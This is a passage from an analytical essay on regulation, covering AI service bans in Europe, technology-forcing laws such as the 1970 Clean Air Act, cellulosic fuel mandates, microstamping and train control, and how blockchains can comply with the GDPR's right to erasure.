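Critics of bans point first to the services that people lose. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The use of tools for getting around online blocks rose at the same time, which may partly explain why the loss was short. Evasion is itself an objection to bans, because a ban that users can get around most harms those who obey the law. The ban also did little for Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training, because the same model kept running in other countries.

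Bans burden the authorities that impose them, too. Spanish, Polish, French and German authorities also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that by March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and the Italian decision had just been overturned. A company may also be able to change which authority it faces by opening an office. Christakis and Monga warn that DeepSeek could escape a dozen parallel investigations this way.

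Defenders reply that a ban does not have to last, because a credible threat of one makes firms redesign. The Cross-Border Data Forum is sure that OpenAI would not have made its changes voluntarily. It gives two more examples, both from Ireland. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object, and filters on what the models produce. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

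The evidence for the reply is good, but in all these cases the firms gave regulators things they already knew how to provide. It is much less clear that the threat of a ban leads firms to invent new ones. When OpenAI could not reliably correct what its model had learned about a person, the Garante accepted erasure instead, and in practice OpenAI's version of erasure was largely a filter. Governments negotiated when nobody could make cloud data both usable by a provider and unreadable to US agencies.

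The cloud episode may also have made the next threat less credible. Companies that moved to a European provider in 2021 paid for something that the law no longer required two years later, while those that waited usually lost nothing unless they were among the few that the authorities pursued. Managers who remember this will probably wait again. US regulators have shown more resolve in a few cases, making companies delete whole models. A European authority that wants firms to believe its threats will have to carry some of them out, and doing so disrupts users least where a replacement already exists. For example, a website that gives up Google Analytics can install another visitor counter the same week.

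## The view that law should demand more than technology can yet do

Under threat of a ban, OpenAI and Meta did things they already knew how to do. Supporters of technology-forcing rules think law can also make firms invent, and they want the legislature to set the requirement at the level needed to protect people's health or rights.

Supporters of this view don't all agree on how far beyond existing technology a rule may go. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) counts a standard as technology-forcing if firms could meet it with methods that have worked in experiments or pilot projects but are not yet in wide commercial use. This definition leaves out requirements for which nobody has even a promising experiment.

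### Why firms wait for a rule

Suppose a $300 device would prevent $600 worth of harm to health in a city of three million. The city would gain, but the driver who pays for the device gets back about a fiftieth of a cent's worth of cleaner air. Few drivers will buy it, so no carmaker can expect to recover the cost of developing it, and one that fitted it anyway would have to charge more than its rivals. *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes an engineer named Myers who spoke for the industry in 1970 and yet supported the Clean Air Act. He thought the technology would develop only if governments limited consumers' choices.

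A mandate removes the disadvantage, because every rival has to fit the device too. Suppliers can use the deadline to estimate how many devices they can sell and from when, so they can raise money for a factory before the first order arrives. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke and found that firms invented in anticipation of regulation as well as in response to it. They also found that regulation did more than public research spending to induce invention.

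A deadline also changes what people in the industry say is possible. As long as the established firms all say that nobody can build the required device, a regulator has little evidence to contradict them. But under a deadline, a supplier with a device to sell or a smaller manufacturer with a better design profits from proving them wrong.

### California's years of waiting

At first, American regulators required only what existing technology could do. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, wanted to require emission controls on new cars sold there. The county's lawyers told him that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until somebody had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market.

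*A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) calls the policy California then adopted "technology-following". The state would require exhaust controls only after its regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. It insisted on two so that the first inventor would not have a monopoly. But the rule gave carmakers a reason not to disclose their progress, since a successful device would bring the requirement closer.

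In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet the state's new limit before 1967. Three months later the regulators certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, so the limit applied from the 1966 model year. In August the carmakers announced that they had their own engine modifications that were better than the independents' devices and ready for 1966.

Competition had shown that the carmakers' estimate was too pessimistic, but the carmakers used none of the four devices. Many of the independent developers left the field, complaining that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. A supplier will contradict the carmakers' estimate only if it expects to sell something.

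In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled the same year under a court order that barred them from sharing unpublished technical information on the subject. According to Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, the order meant that nobody knew how far the technology had got when Congress tightened the law a year later.

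### The deadline of 1975

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. Senator Edmund Muskie, its chief sponsor, said that protecting health might mean asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

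The date was partly a political tool. The Nixon administration had suggested 1980. *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels 2020) traces the earlier deadline mainly to Senator Thomas Eagleton, who did not claim to know that industry could meet it. He told his colleagues that Congress might well amend the law within a few years, but that without a date the work could drag on into the 1990s.

Carmakers protested, and Lee Iacocca of Ford said that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Tom Jorling, a committee lawyer, recalled that a General Motors technician told him privately during a meeting that the company would build a clean car if Congress told it to. Jorling told the story decades later, so it is weak evidence about what General Motors could do in 1970, but the committee also received internal documents anonymously that undercut the industry's testimony.

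Congress did let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them, effective technology was unavailable, a National Academy of Sciences study did not contradict this, and the public interest required the delay. This partly answered Fuller's worry about officials who must either punish honest failure or overlook it.

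Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, refused them all, and four went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington to which Congress had assigned such cases. The court's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) examines at length how anyone can prove that something cannot be done.

Carmakers and suppliers had given the EPA results from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay clean. The EPA nevertheless predicted that cars would meet the limits. It multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at 50,000. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used an average factor of 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted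 0.40 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, its estimated emissions at 50,000 would be 0.32 grams per mile with the EPA's factor, which is within the limit of 0.41, but 1.00 with the Academy's, which is more than twice the limit.

The court rejected the carmakers' argument that only existing technology counted as available. The EPA was allowed to predict progress, since engineers would have about two more years to work. But once the carmakers had produced their test results, the EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable. It had not done this, so the court sent the decision back.

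The court also compared the two possible mistakes. A needless one-year delay would do little harm to the air, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing the delay could cause great economic damage. In theory the EPA had the power to shut down the car industry, but the judges thought this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", given how many jobs depended on cars.

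An EPA official had argued for refusing the delay because the agency could always relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court worried that this would hurt Ford, which was ahead of General Motors in the most promising technology. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute, it would probably set them where the slowest company could meet them, leaving Ford with cars that cost more and drove worse. European companies that moved their data out of American clouds in 2021 later faced much the same disadvantage.

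### Catalysts arrive late

Ruckelshaus announced his new decision in April 1973. His reasons, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), show that the remaining problem was largely scale. Some unconventional engines could already meet the limits, but nobody could build enough of them by 1975. The practical solution was the catalytic converter, a unit in the exhaust pipe in which platinum and similar metals help burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Carmakers feared that production would stall if they had to fit it to every car at once.

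He suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones. In most of the country, most models could meet the interim limits without a catalyst, but in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, the limits were strict enough to require one. Every carmaker that sold there would learn to mass-produce catalysts while fitting them to only a small part of its output.

The technology then spread faster than the interim limits required. According to the National Research Council, no new American car had a catalyst in 1974, and about 81% had one in 1975. Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA had also ordered the fuel industry to make suitable unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974, which carmakers could not have arranged themselves.

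Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. The three-way catalyst removes them along with the other two pollutants, but only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel almost exactly right, at about 14.7 to 1 by weight. This takes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that continually adjusts the fuel. About 69% of 1981 cars had three-way catalysts or fuel injection. Johnson points out that nobody had foreseen that exhaust limits would put computers into cars.

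The White House (1975) proposed looser limits to save fuel and to avoid newly recognised health risks from the catalysts. In 1977 Congress postponed the original limits again and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. The following figures come from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car (grams per mile) | Original limit (grams per mile) | Model year first set for it | Model year it applied nationally |
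|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The EPA waived even the 1981 deadline for carbon monoxide for about a third of petrol cars in the 1981 and 1982 model years. Even with a deadline, the work on nitrogen oxides went on into the 1990s, as Eagleton had feared. But the interim limits were also strict. By 1975 the national limit for carbon monoxide was already about a sixth of what an uncontrolled car emitted.

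Chen and colleagues estimate that emission controls on a 1981 car cost roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. While Congress and the EPA were debating the limits, regulators tended to underestimate the cost and carmakers tended to overestimate it, usually by a wider margin. So the carmakers were wrong to predict ruin, but they were right that they could not meet the 1970 limits on time with all their models.

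### Did the rule cause the inventions?

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) tried to measure the effect through patents. They searched US patent records by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to discard irrelevant results, and found 2,098 patents on car emission control that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998.

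They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car. They then tested whether higher costs were followed by more patent applications in later years, separately for each of seven periods. They controlled for the total number of car patents so that a general boom in car technology would not be mistaken for an effect of the rules. Some calculations covered only the 15 firms with the most patents and allowed for lasting differences between them.

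The link was positive and statistically significant in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time of the two most demanding acts, and was stronger in the first period. Patenting fell from the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s, while the limits were postponed or unchanged. Carmakers and their suppliers both responded to the rules. American firms responded with more patents than foreign firms only in the early 1970s.

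The timing is hard to explain without the rules. But a patent is evidence of an attempt, whether or not it worked on the road, and patents vary enormously in value. The measure of strictness is also open to doubt, because the cost of the equipment depends on the technology engineers chose as well as on what the law required. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the research replaced other research the same firms would have done.

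### Engines programmed for the test

A rule that specifies a result needs a test, and firms may learn to pass the test without achieving the result. US regulators tested diesel truck engines in a laboratory, measuring emissions over a fixed sequence of speeds and loads. In the 1990s, manufacturers programmed the engines to switch to fuel-saving settings during steady motorway driving, which the test hardly covered. With these settings, the engines emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory.

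In 1998 the main manufacturers agreed to a settlement with the EPA worth $1 billion. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) criticises the EPA for using a lawsuit to impose new requirements that it should have opened to public comment. Caterpillar, one of the manufacturers, helped fund the work, but the complaint about procedure is still fair.

Volkswagen went further, using software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In spring 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their report of May 2014 showed that two Volkswagens had exceeded the US limit many times over. The EPA accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A BMW in the same road tests mostly stayed within the limit,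 so a diesel car could meet the requirement, though meeting it in a small, cheap one would have cost more than Volkswagen wanted to spend. The cheating lasted because regulators rarely checked cars on the road.

### The fuel that hardly anyone made

In 2007 Congress tried to force the development of cellulosic biofuel. Most American ethanol comes from maize kernels, which are also food, while cellulosic biofuel comes from stalks, grass and wood, whose sugars are locked in tough fibres. Chemists could release these sugars in the laboratory, but nobody was doing so profitably on a large scale. The Energy Independence and Security Act required refiners and importers to use 100 million gallons of the fuel in 2010, 250 million in 2011, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022.

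Producers made no qualifying cellulosic biofuel in 2010 or 2011, and only about 20,000 gallons in 2012. Under the act, if the EPA projected that output would fall below the statutory volume, it had to lower the requirement to the projected amount and offer refiners credits to buy in place of the fuel. But the EPA's projections were still much too high, at 6.6 million gallons for 2011 and 8.65 million for 2012, so refiners had to buy credits to cover fuel that producers had not made.

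The oil industry sued. In *API v. EPA* (2013), the same appeals court that had decided the car case struck down the projection for 2012. The EPA had deliberately made it optimistic to encourage the new industry, but the court held that the act called for a neutral estimate. The judges accepted that Congress may force technology by pressing firms that can develop it. However, they summed up the EPA's message to the fuel's producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers," since the refiners were only customers for this fuel.

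Output grew later, mainly because the EPA decided in 2014 that gas from landfills and some farm waste could qualify as cellulosic fuel when used in vehicles. This gas soon made up nearly all of the total. For 2022 the EPA required 630 million gallons, about 4% of the statutory figure. Plants making liquid fuel from stalks continued to struggle. DuPont opened a large one in Iowa in 2015 and gave it up two years later.

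The way the relief worked was part of the trouble, because a requirement that falls with expected output guarantees a buyer for whatever fuel exists but puts little pressure on anyone to make more. The remaining pressure fell on refiners, who could have built their own plants but had no special skill in breaking down wood.

### Pistols that mark their cartridges

California passed its microstamping law in the same year. When a semi-automatic pistol fires, it throws out the empty cartridge case, which police often find at the scene. The law required new models to stamp a microscopic code identifying the gun onto each case, from at least two places inside the pistol. The requirement would take effect once the state's Department of Justice had certified that patents did not prevent more than one manufacturer from using the technology. The department certified this in May 2013, but the law did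 not require anyone to certify that the technology worked in a mass-produced gun.

A 2008 study at the University of California, Davis, found that engraving a code on the tip of the firing pin was a feasible way to mark cartridges, though legibility varied with the gun and the ammunition. The manufacturers objected mainly to the second mark, which they said no part of a pistol could make legibly. No company released a model that complied. Older models on the state's approved list could stay on sale, so companies kept selling those, and Californians could not buy newer designs from a shop.

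Two trade associations asked the courts to block the law, arguing that it was impossible to obey and citing a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities". In *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California* (2018), the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim. It held that the maxim helps judges interpret statutes, and may sometimes excuse a person who cannot comply, but does not allow a court to strike a statute down. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a pistol could make two legible marks.

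In 2020 the legislature partly conceded the technical objection by reducing the requirement to one mark from July 2022, but still no new models appeared. In March 2023 a federal judge suspended the requirement under the constitutional right to bear arms, noting that the state had approved no new semi-automatic pistol model since 2013. California appealed against other parts of the order but did not try to keep microstamping in force during the appeal, and manufacturers began adding models again. Later that year, 16 years after the original law, the legislature passed a new version that added a feasibility test. It is to bind dealers from 2028, but only if the Department of Justice finds the technology viable.

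Gun buyers mostly dislike microstamping, and no manufacturer had anything to gain from being first. A company that produced a working model would have destroyed the industry's main argument against the law and annoyed its own customers. Carmakers in California kept quiet before 1964 out of the same reluctance, but independent suppliers spoke up.

### Trains that brake themselves

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress ordered railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system tracks each train's position and speed, compares them with signals and speed limits, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

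The science was established, since some lines already had equipment of this kind. The hard part was making it work everywhere at once. American railways run trains on each other's tracks, so each company's locomotives have to communicate with the equipment of all the others. The railways also needed radio frequencies and about 22,000 new masts, and in 2013 federal regulators temporarily halted construction of the masts because nobody had reviewed their effect on historic and tribal sites.

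Almost every railway was going to miss the deadline. In 2015 they warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law, which would have closed commuter lines and left water plants without chlorine. In October Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with two more years for railways that had by then installed all their equipment, acquired their frequencies and met other conditions. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

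The delay contributed to three deaths in December 2017, when an Amtrak train took a bend far too fast near DuPont, Washington. Investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the accident. But the government estimated in 2010 that the mandate's costs would be about 20 times its safety benefits. Technology forcing can produce a technology that works but isn't worth its price, and a list of successes won't show this unless it includes the costs.

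### What separated the cases

| | Car exhaust | Cellulosic fuel | Microstamping | Train control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Grams per mile in a set test | Gallons used per year | Legible code in two places, later one | Automatic braking on specified lines |
| Science when the law passed | Promising prototypes | Laboratory and pilot plants | One mark plausible, the second doubtful | Working systems on some lines |
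| Who gained by succeeding | Catalyst suppliers, rival carmakers | Fuel producers, but refiners paid for failure | Hardly anyone in the industry | A few equipment suppliers |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per car | Purchase of credits | No new models, old ones still on sale | Fines, or halting traffic |
| Relief | One-year suspension, then Congress | Automatic yearly reduction | None for unworkable technology | Congress, later with conditions |
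| Result | Success, 5 to 18 years late | Small output, mostly gas | No compliant model under the original law | Success, 5 years late |

All four laws had a target that somebody could in principle measure, so a measurable target alone does not predict success, though it probably still matters. The right to erasure is one reason computer scientists work on machine unlearning, although it was not designed to encourage research. But Article 17 sets no test for whether they have succeeded.

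How close the science was seems to matter more. Both successes began with equipment that already worked in some setting, and engineers then had to make it durable, cheap or compatible. But cellulosic fuel had also worked in some setting, and it failed when companies tried to make it in bulk. A legislature would have had trouble telling these cases apart beforehand.

Rivalry and penalties seem to work together. A government can punish one company if the others have complied, but no government will close its whole car industry or rail network, and the firms know this. Ford and Chrysler had to consider that General Motors might meet the standard, and all three had to watch Honda, which was planning to sell an engine that needed no catalyst. By contrast, nearly all the railways were late, and Congress backed down.

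The airbag's history supports the point about penalties because it involves the same carmakers in the same years. Federal safety regulators ordered front-seat protection that would work without the passenger's help, in practice airbags, by July 1973. After years of delays and reversals, airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how governments implement such policies strongly affects what firms develop. In earlier work they pointed out that the safety agency could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA needed Congress to allow any delay beyond its short suspension. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from lobbying the safety agency.

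Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, find this explanation incomplete because it leaves out how the technology itself develops. Carmakers had airbags as early as 1973, but perfecting a system takes more than introducing it, and much depends on how well carmakers and suppliers work together. Both explanations may be right, but two technologies are too few to tell how much each contributes.

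A strict rule can be easier to defend if the law provides a way to relax it, as the D.C. Circuit argued when it sent the car case back. Whether this also weakens the rule depends on the terms of relief. Carmakers had to prove good faith to get a suspension, which lasted one year, and the railways' last extension went only to those that had already bought and installed the equipment. Both conditions rewarded firms for trying, whereas the yearly reduction for cellulosic fuel depended only on how much fuel the EPA expected to be produced.

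### How much a few famous cases can prove

The car case alone shows that an industry can be wrong, or less than candid, when it says a requirement will ruin it, and that a technology-forcing law can work in a large and politically powerful industry. But a legislature cannot learn how often these laws succeed from examples picked because they are well known, however many it collects.

Even the car case is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than three dozen economic studies of federal air quality rules and found, with minor exceptions, no rigorous retrospective research on the effects of tailpipe limits. American air has become far cleaner since 1970, but that does not show how much of the improvement came from those limits or whether a tax on pollution would have achieved it more cheaply.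 The supporting research also comes from a small group of researchers. David Hounshell co-wrote the patent study, the comparison with airbags and the work on sulphur dioxide.

There are only four main cases and five conditions, so a determined reader can make almost any condition look decisive. The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out. For example, drivers could still buy a car after 1975 and hardly noticed the catalytic converter, whereas many gun owners saw microstamping as an attack on them.

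A fairer test would start with every statute that set a deadline existing technology could not meet, regardless of how it turned out. These would probably include more failures than the famous cases do, because historians have less to write about when a legislature quietly postpones a deadline or repeals a clause.

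## Is erasure from a blockchain impossible, or prevented by design?

Cryptographers have been working on an erasable blockchain since at least 2016, though the EU never set a deadline for inventing one. Meanwhile, regulators have had to decide what to accept from companies that use existing blockchains. Whether the company with the customer records had a way to comply depends mostly on when it looked for one.

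### Why one record is so hard to delete

Blockchains rely on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose the chain has 1,000 blocks and the customer's record is in block 400. Each block contains the hash of the block before it. If the company blanks out the customer's name, the hash of block 400 changes and no longer matches the one in block 401. The company can write the new hash into block 401, but that changes the hash of block 401 and breaks the link to block 402. To repair the chain, the company has to rewrite all 600 later blocks.

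An ordinary computer can calculate 600 hashes in well under a second, so the broken links alone would not prevent erasure. But each Bitcoin block must also contain the solution to a puzzle that takes an enormous amount of computing to find, and every rewritten block needs a new solution. *Redactable Blockchain* (Ateniese, Magri and colleagues, 2017) estimates that replacing a block from five years ago would take about five years, assuming similar computing power.

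The company would also need the agreement of the people who run the nodes, the computers that hold copies of the chain. Unless those people decide to accept the altered version, their nodes will reject it. Ethereum, another large public chain, no longer uses puzzles. It selects the makers of new blocks partly by how much of its currency they have put at stake. Rewriting its history would therefore take less computing, but it would still need the consent of the people who run its nodes.

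### Whose agreement it takes

On a permissionless chain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can run a node, read the ledger and add to it. On a permissioned chain, an authority or a group decides who may take part. Five banks sharing such a chain could agree by contract to delete a record whenever one of them receives a valid request, and then rewrite the later blocks together. *Blockchain and the GDPR* (2018), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes chains controlled by a single organisation as ordinary distributed databases that raise no specific GDPR issues.

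Permissionless chains can change too. *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024), a study by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), lists immutability among common misunderstandings about the technology. It describes immutability as a goal that participants have agreed on and can agree to change. Its best-known example is the DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the fund's code and took about $40 million. Most of the network switched to new software that reversed the theft, but a minority kept using the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

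This example is weaker evidence that erasure is possible than it looks. The new software moved the money back but did not delete the blocks that recorded the theft, and the split left a second public chain with the same history. Getting most people to accept the change is enough for a refund but not for erasure, which fails if one public copy survives.

The AEPD also points out that a few large groups make most of the new blocks, and that a small circle of developers has great influence over the software. An authority that wanted a change might therefore need to persuade fewer people than the number of nodes suggests. But those people can only change the official version and cannot wipe other people's disks.

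### Putting a stand-in on the chain

A company that has not yet written anything to the chain has much better options. It can keep the customer's record off-chain and use a hash of that record as the reference on the chain. An auditor can later hash the record again and check that the two hashes match.

A plain hash does little to protect data that are easy to guess. Suppose the company writes the hash of the customer's ten-digit phone number to the chain. There are ten billion possible numbers, so a machine that tests a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds and find the match. Anyone could recover the phone number this way, even after the company had deleted its own copy. The EDPB considers plain hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public chain.

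A keyed hash mixes a long secret key into the calculation. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same machine would need about 10²² years to try them all. Without the key, even someone who already knows the phone number can't check whether it is on the chain, and once the company destroys the key, neither can the company. Each record needs its own key, though. If all records shared one key, the company could not destroy it to erase one customer without losing the ability to verify the rest, and two entries for the same phone number would have the same hash, so anyone could link them.

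Encrypting a record on the chain and later destroying the key is riskier than putting only a hash there, because the full record stays public in encrypted form. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the chain exists indefinitely, and tells controllers to take quantum computers into account. A hash is too short to contain a long record, so breaking the hash function would at worst let someone confirm a guess.

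Cryptographic commitments give the strongest protection in theory. A commitment is a value that ties the company to a piece of data without revealing it. In one common scheme, the company combines the phone number with a random number so that any phone number could have produced the same commitment, given the right random number. After the company deletes both numbers, no amount of computing can reveal the phone number from the commitment. However, a much more powerful computer might let a dishonest company claim that it had committed to different data. This would make the ledger less useful as evidence but would not expose the customer.

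None of these methods hides who took part in a transaction. On most public chains, every user has an address, a long string of characters that appears in each of their transactions. If the customer paid from her own digital wallet, her address appears on the chain with the payment and every other transaction from that wallet. The company can delete its record linking the address to her, but the exchange where she bought the currency may still know whose it is. The EDPB insists that limits on keeping data also apply to addresses, but accepts that most chains need visible addresses to work. Some newer chains hide them with zero-knowledge proofs, which let users prove that a payment is valid without showing who made it. The EDPB notes that whatever replaces the address may still be personal data.

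### Chains that allow editing

Ateniese and colleagues designed a blockchain that authorised people can edit. They compare it to putting a padlock on each link. For anyone without the key, the chain is as hard to change as an ordinary one, but a key holder can open a link, replace a block and close the link again.

The padlock is a chameleon hash, a hash function with a secret key that lets its holder change the data while keeping the hash the same. In a simple version, the hash depends on the sum *m* + *x* × *r*, where *m* is the data written as a number, *r* is a random number stored next to the data, and *x* is the secret key. Suppose *m* is 12, *r* is 3 and *x* is 5, so that the sum is 27. To change the data from 12 to 2, the key holder needs an *r* for which 2 + 5 × *r* is still 27, which is 5. The hash stays the same, so all the later blocks still fit. (Real systems use enormous numbers,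 and anyone can calculate the hash without learning the key.)

In the simple version, a single edit reveals the key. Anyone who kept the old entry can see that the data fell by 10 while the random number rose by 2, so the key must be 5. With it, they could rewrite the chain as they liked. Ateniese and colleagues developed an improved hash that stays secure however many edits become public. But *Redactable Blockchains*, a survey of such designs by Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues (2025), finds that key exposure is still among their main weaknesses.

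Somebody also has to hold the key, and Ateniese and colleagues suggest giving it to the block makers or a central auditor, or splitting it among several authorities. With the consulting firm Accenture, they developed a prototype for permissioned networks that can require all the key holders to agree to an edit and leaves a permanent "scar" on the edited block. This arrangement suits a group of banks, but people who chose a public chain to avoid having anyone in charge will probably object.

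For public chains, Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan (2019), in *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting*, replaced the key with a vote among block makers. Data protection was not their only reason, since Interpol had drawn attention to harmful and possibly illegal files in the Bitcoin ledger. Calandra and colleagues note that such votes can take days and depend on the voters' honesty.

Editing a blockchain doesn't remove the copies that people made beforehand. Ateniese and colleagues accept this and reply that the aim is compliance. They say a law-abiding node can delete its old copy and pass an audit, which is impossible on an ordinary chain. That is a fair standard for judging a company, but it is less reassuring for the customer, because anyone who kept an old copy can compare it with the new one and see exactly which entries somebody wanted to remove.

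Calandra and colleagues conclude that most of these designs are still research projects or prototypes, and that adding them to Bitcoin or Ethereum would be expensive and slow. They fit private chains better, but the owner of a private chain could usually have used an ordinary database instead.

### The Spanish experiment

The AEPD wanted to show that erasure needs no new cryptography. In 2024 it set up a small private chain with the official Ethereum software and created seven accounts and two smart contracts (programs stored on the chain). The chain recorded 19 transactions, five of which involved the account the AEPD planned to erase.

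A script first searched for every trace of that account in the blocks, balances, contract storage and transaction receipts. It then overwrote the account's address with a string of repeated letters. For transactions the account had sent, the script overwrote part of the digital signature instead, because anyone can work out the sender's address from the signature.

The AEPD put the altered records into a new version of the software and installed it on each node. The nodes marked their new blocks to signal support, and when four of the last five blocks carried the mark, every node replaced its old records. Afterwards, a program for viewing the chain could display only the 14 other transactions.

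The AEPD did not repair the broken hashes. The chain kept running because nodes rely on their own databases and don't constantly recheck old blocks. So the experiment shows that a chain can keep running with a deliberate inconsistency if everyone who runs it agrees to ignore it.

Agreement was easy to get in this case because the network consisted of two nodes on one laptop, according to AEPD's technical annex, *Blockchain and the right to suppression* (2024). The nodes agreed on new blocks through a method that relies on known, approved participants, and the Ethereum developers have since removed that method from the software. The script also needed the source code of every contract in which the address appeared.

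The plan would be much harder to carry out on the real Ethereum. The AEPD proposes collecting erasure requests and acting on them every month, or every three months in justified cases, to meet the GDPR's time limits. Each round would be a hard fork, an update that every node must install to stay on the same chain, and anyone could avoid an erasure by refusing the update. Ethereum has had about twenty hard forks in ten years by the AEPD's count, or about two a year, and the plan would require between four and twelve a year.

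The AEPD does not present its experiment as a product, and it stresses that ignoring data protection at the design stage is already a breach. It also asks when a claim of technical impossibility is really reluctance to apply existing solutions. The experiment is strong evidence that reluctance is the problem for permissioned chains, but it is much weaker evidence about a network of thousands of strangers.

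### From the CNIL to the EDPB

The CNIL was one of the first authorities to take a position, and its position was fairly encouraging. In 2018 it wrote that encryption, keyed hashes and commitments do not have quite the same effect as erasure but let companies "come closer" to what the GDPR requires. According to the lawyer Marolleau (2018), the CNIL reasoned that deleting the off-chain data and the information needed to verify the hash cuts off access to the proof on the chain. The CNIL left open whether this was close enough. It also told companies to ask very early whether they needed a blockchain.

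The EDPB published draft guidelines in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. By then the emphasis had moved from fixing existing chains to choosing which chain to use. In the guidelines, the EDPB requires erasure "by design" and tells companies to prefer permissioned chains. It also says companies should not write personal data to a chain that will outlast their need for the data, unless they can later prevent anyone from identifying the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

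The accepted route is therefore anonymisation. When a customer asks for erasure, the company deletes the off-chain data that could identify her, and the entry on the chain becomes a meaningless string that only helps to verify the other entries. The EDPB admits that this is difficult in practice and recommends other tools to anyone who does not need a blockchain's strong protection against tampering. If a company planned for neither deletion nor anonymisation, it may have to delete the whole chain.

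The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent about methods. One passage recommends keyed hashes and commitments as ways to prove that a record exists, but a later one advises against putting hashed data on a chain at all. A cautious company would probably choose a commitment, which the later passage does not mention.

Correcting a mistake is sometimes easier than erasing it. The company can add a transaction that cancels the wrong one, though the EDPB points out that the mistake will still be visible. If the error is harmful enough that the person needs it removed, the company faces the same problem as with erasure.

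### What the industry asked for

In its response to the draft, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) asked the central question of whether destroying the key to encrypted data counts as erasure under Article 17. The Global Blockchain Business Council (GBBC), an international trade body, argued that it should. In its *Response to EDPB Draft Guidelines 02/2025*, GBBC proposed treating the right to erasure as fulfilled whenever a company can show that nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person again. This is close to the EDPB's own test for anonymisation, so the two sides disagree less about the goal than about whether particular methods achieve it.

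The EDPB did not approve any method in advance. It says in its consultation report that it clarified the matter in a footnote, but that footnote covers addresses and other transaction data and does not mention destroying keys. In the guidelines, the EDPB repeats that encrypted personal data are still personal data, which is true while somebody has the key but doesn't settle whether it remains true once nobody does.

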